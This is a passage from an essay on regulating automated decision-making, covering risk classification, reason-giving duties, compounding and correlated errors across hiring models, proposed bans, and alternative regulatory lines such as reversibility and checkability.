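The way regulators measure risk can also favour people who are already well off. Fry (2025) argues in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that how such policies define and calculate risks reproduces existing inequalities. For example, if a regulator measured harm by lost income, wrongly rejecting someone for a £90,000 job would count three times as much as wrongly rejecting someone for a £30,000 one, although the second person might need the job more.

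These are strong objections to letting organisations classify themselves, but a regulator could classify their systems instead. A rule that covers every decision would avoid the need to classify, but it would lead to new arguments about what counts as a decision. The train company might say that its model only "sorts" claims, just as Dana's employer might say that its model only ranks applicants.

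### Are reasons owed only for important decisions?

Some duties may not depend on how much is at stake. If a train company's model refuses a refund because the company's records wrongly show that the train was on time, the passenger needs to know the reason to correct the error. If the model refuses people with foreign names more often, it discriminates against them whether they lose £5 or £5,000. A public authority needs legal grounds for small decisions as well as large ones.

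Requiring a reason for every decision would add costs, but these can be very low when explicit rules determine the result. The train company's software could state that the train was 14 minutes late and that refunds start at 15. If a language model weighed each passenger's story, the company would need to test whether the model's stated reason had affected the result, and that could easily cost more than £5. A duty to give reasons for every decision would encourage organisations to use explicit rules for small decisions, which would often be better for everyone.

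However, passengers might not want a letter about every refusal, and few would spend an hour contesting £5. Giving them a right to a short reason on request would cost the company less than sending everyone an explanation. An auditor could also use the answers to see which reasons the company gives most often, which could help even passengers who never ask.

### How small errors add up

A decision can also be more serious than it looks because it is one of a series. Suppose Dana must pass ten automated screens, including a form, a personality test, a game and a recorded interview, and each wrongly rejects 2% of the qualified people who reach it. If the errors are independent and Dana is qualified, her chance of passing all ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Together, the screens reject about 18% of qualified applicants, although the supplier of each could truthfully advertise a 2% error rate. To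 keep the total at 2%, each screen could wrongly reject only about 0.2%.

A law can address the combined effect of small evaluations without covering every decision. It could treat the whole hiring process as one high-risk use and require the employer to measure how many qualified applicants remain at the end. This is harder when organisations make the small evaluations for other purposes. A customer's rating of one phone call has almost no consequences, but a year of ratings may affect which shifts a worker gets, then their bonus, then whether they keep their job. By the time someone makes a high-risk decision, it may be impossible to check the ratings behind it.

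The 18% figure assumes that the screens make independent errors. If all ten wrongly rejected the same people, the total would be only 2%. Shared errors therefore help qualified applicants as a group when they have to pass every screen. They hurt these applicants when ten employers each use one screen and an applicant needs to pass only one, because 2% would be rejected by all ten employers, compared with practically none if the errors were independent.

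### One model behind many employers

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman use the term "algorithmic leviathan" for a system that makes the same judgements across much of a field. They start from the claim that an employer who rejects an applicant for a silly reason, such as the colour of her shoelaces, doesn't usually wrong her by being arbitrary. The employer has chosen badly by its own standards, but she has no right to an employer that pursues its own interests efficiently. Rejecting her because of her race would wrong her, but not because it was arbitrary.

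The situation changes if most employers use the same system. When a thousand managers each have their own odd preferences, an applicant rejected by one can apply to another. If one model replaces them all, the same preferences apply everywhere, and she may be unable to find work. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of an important part of life, such as employment or credit, needs a justification. A silly criterion can't justify it, and even a sensible criterion might not, because it shows only that excluding her suits the employers. An audit could miss this problem, since a model may treat every race and gender equally and still reject the same individuals every time.

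They propose making the decisions less uniform. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but one wrongly rejects Alice and the other wrongly rejects Juan. If every employer uses the first model, Alice never gets an interview. If the software instead picks one of the two models at random for each decision, Alice and Juan will each get some interviews, without any loss of accuracy for the employers.

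However, random choices would conflict with the aim of treating applicants for the same job consistently. An employer could avoid this conflict by choosing a model at random for each vacancy and using it for everyone who applies. Alice and Juan would then be assessed by the same model whenever they applied for the same job, though the model would vary over a series of applications.

### Do different models reject the same people?

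Buying AI models from different suppliers may not make their decisions independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided.

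The same researchers simulated a market in which 20 employers advertised the same job and each interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the employers had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have got no interview. When each employer used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. Any sensible recruiter would probably have rejected some of them, so the 20% figure doesn't measure how many people the models wrongly excluded.

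Bommasani, Creel and colleagues studied about four million real job applications that a single supplier, pymetrics, had screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics trained models to compare their play with that of an employer's current staff. On average, the models recommended rejecting 41.8% of applications. If every position had rejected people independently at that rate, about 3% of those who applied to four positions would have failed the screening for all four, but 10% did. Of those who applied to ten, 4% failed all ten screenings, compared with roughly 0.02% on the same simple calculation. When the researchers allowed for differences between positions, they still found more applicants failing every screening than chance would produce.

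They then checked whether this happens with ordinary employers, using data from the field experiment at 108 large American companies. The number of applicants rejected by every company was about what we would expect if the companies had decided independently. The difference may be because the companies didn't all use one supplier, but the two studies also covered different jobs and stages of hiring.

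The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the supplier's models. Every applicant would have passed at least 52 of them, although passing meant only that a recruiter might look at the application. But people apply for jobs they want and could do. Within a realistic range of jobs, an applicant needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected every time to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently.

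This study examined games and purpose-built models, and it didn't test whether they measured people's ability to do the job. Applicants' results also stayed on file for up to 330 days, so two employers might be judging results from the same game session. A language model would assess a CV anew for each application, although an applicant may send the same CV to several employers.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested language models more directly by having ten open models, each from a different company, choose between two synthetic candidates for the same job. It counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. The share of candidates excluded was 5.6% before the models' post-training, which includes alignment training, and 17.3% after it. If each model had been equally likely to prefer either candidate, independently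 of the others, the share would have been about 1%.

Most of the increase occurred because post-training made the models better at recognising relevant qualifications, so they agreed more about which candidate was better. But it also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older people. The exclusion rate was 20.1% for candidates over 45 and 14.5% for those under 35. In this test, exclusion means losing to one rival for one job, so the researchers haven't shown that a fifth of older workers would be unable to find any work.

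It is also unclear how much shared judgements harm applicants overall. Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Peng and Garg that applicants can benefit on average. Employers still have the same number of jobs to fill, so about as many people get hired, and those with several offers can choose the one they like best. But an applicant whom every employer ranks last doesn't benefit. On this view, the harm falls on fewer people and is worse for each of them.

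These results are evidence against assessing risk one decision at a time and against expecting accuracy to solve the problem. Each employer might have good grounds for rejecting a candidate, but none can see what the others did. Bone and colleagues therefore want central regulators to run standard audits that compare different companies' biases. Bommasani and colleagues warn that averages can hide disparities. In the pymetrics data, Black applicants' overall pass rate was 90% of White applicants', above the 80% that American regulators use as a warning threshold. But when the researchers examined positions separately, the ratio was below 80% by a statistically significant margin in 10.6% of them.

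### Prohibitions or safeguards?

If so many harms escape notices, reviews and audits, perhaps lawmakers should forbid some uses of AI altogether. Hartzog, Richards and colleagues argue for this in *Against AI Half Measures*. They call four common remedies "vital" but think each fails on its own: openness about how systems work, technical work to reduce bias, companies' own ethical codes, and rights that individuals can exercise.

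A person can learn how a system works and still have no power to change the result. A system that treats all groups equally can still help an employer dominate its staff. Companies can ignore ethical codes that nobody enforces, and individuals can't solve a problem that affects a whole market. The authors worry more that such measures make people think the problem has been solved. They think companies have turned similar procedures in privacy law into box-checking. They want lawmakers to ask whether a system should exist at all, ban the most dangerous ones, and impose duties of loyalty and care on the companies behind the rest.

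AI Now Institute's *Ban or Restrict Local Government Use of Harmful AI Technologies* would ban AI uses including social scoring, emotion detection, predictive policing and denying health insurance claims. It also recommends that local governments avoid AI in critical decisions, because some of those decisions can't be put right afterwards. Where agencies use it anyway, the paper would also require them to offer an opt-out beforehand, an explanation afterwards and an appeal to a human.

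The evidence on human review and self-explanations supports some of this criticism, but it doesn't show that all procedures fail. Counterfactual audits, for example, found hidden biases.

Critics of bans can point to the benefits people would lose. For example, Newsom was concerned about losing rewards for good customer ratings, and Huq hopes machines could bring accuracy. A ban is also hard to enforce when people such as judges and teachers use chatbots privately. Its benefits also depend on how well people do the job instead.

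Even a carefully limited ban can let a model influence the decisions it is barred from making. Suppose an insurer may use a model to approve health claims but not to deny them. The model approves 8,000 of 10,000 claims and sends the other 2,000 to staff. Because the staff know that the model didn't approve these claims, they may be more inclined to refuse them. The insurer could mix in some claims that the model would have approved, so that staff couldn't tell how the model had assessed a claim just from receiving it.

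The case for a ban is strongest when a system's purpose would be wrong even if the system worked perfectly. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that SB 7 would have banned using automated systems to infer a worker's religion or to discipline workers for unionising. Proskauer explains that the narrower law Newsom later signed similarly forbids employers to use these systems to infer protected characteristics, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then punish them. Newsom had objected to notices about innocuous tools, but he accepted outright bans on a few harmful purposes.

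### Where else could the line go?

A law could impose light duties on every organisation that automates decisions, increase those duties with the possible harm, and ban only a few uses. At a minimum, each organisation would keep a record of its automated decisions, name someone responsible for them and give a short reason on request. Somebody would then have to answer for every decision, and regulators would have the information to discover when a supposedly minor use is serious. But even these light duties may burden a small business, so the law would have to let it rely on its supplier's records.

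Other designs draw the line according to some feature of the decision.

| Basis for the line | Reason for restricting AI that it serves | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of the effect | Preventing the most harmful errors | Small harms to many people |
| Reversibility | Giving people time to correct errors | Errors that nobody contests |
| Discretion | Leaving moral and legal judgement to people | Mistakes in applying simple rules |
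| Whether someone can check the output | Catching errors and making reasons contestable | Checkable facts that shouldn't count |

A wrong refund refusal matters less than a wrong medical decision because it is easier to reverse. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes how a bank might restrict an autonomous system according to both reversibility and the amount of money involved. The system could carry out small, reversible acts alone. People would check intermediate ones afterwards and approve larger ones beforehand, and the system would never be allowed to perform certain acts. The paper leaves the thresholds for later work.

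*When Not to Automate* (2026) adds an argument for caution, based on four examples of deciding whether to keep people in a role. An organisation that keeps them can still automate the role later, but it may be unable to undo the damage from automating too soon. That is a good reason to wait when people do the work tolerably well. It is a weaker reason when human decisions also do irreversible harm, as when people lose weeks in custody waiting for a bail hearing.

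Many decisions can be reversed only in theory. An employer can apologise to Dana, but once it has hired someone else, it probably won't dismiss that person to hire her. The train company can pay a refund late, provided the passenger knows the refusal was wrong. Lawmakers who base restrictions on reversibility should therefore consider whether a correction is likely to come in time, which depends on notices and appeals as well as on the decision itself.

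The German and Finnish rules are based on discretion, and California's SB 947 takes a similar approach. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, the bill covers systems that "assist or replace human discretionary decisionmaking" and materially affect people. It explicitly excludes spam filters, calculators and databases. This partly answers Newsom's complaint about innocuous tools without asking employers to estimate risk. The definition still covers productivity scores and attendance analytics if they influence dismissals.

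Restricting AI only in decisions that require discretion fits the arguments about mercy and about who should develop the law, but it does less to prevent plain mistakes. Catherine Taylor lost her housing assistance because a background check confused her with another person, and telling two people apart requires no moral judgement.

A requirement that outputs be checkable would have caught that mistake. A model could report facts from Dana's CV, but it could not reject her on a score for "fit" unless the employer could test the score independently. SB 947 similarly forbids employers to use an output that a reviewer can't corroborate. Such a rule is partly a procedure and partly a ban, and it gives employers a reason to buy systems whose output they can verify.

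But people often can't verify human judgements of fit either. A rule that held only models to this standard might lead employers to go back to interviews in which a manager decides on instinct. Checking that a fact is true also doesn't show that it should count. A recruiter could confirm that Dana took two years off to care for a parent, and the employer might still be wrong to hold it against her.

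These lines often fall in different places, as the automated pension and the €200 grant showed, though supporters of risk tiers sometimes assume that they roughly coincide. *Bounding the Black Box* also reports an objection by Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt that the AI Act equates acceptable risk with trustworthiness. Similarly, the case for human judges doesn't depend only on how often a model errs.

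Each line in the table applies to one decision at a time, so none of them shows whether many organisations are rejecting the same person. A light duty on everyone would help. If every employer told a regulator which model and version it used, the regulator could run the same test CVs through the most common models and see which CVs they all rejected. It could then ask the suppliers to find out why, or encourage large employers to vary their models.
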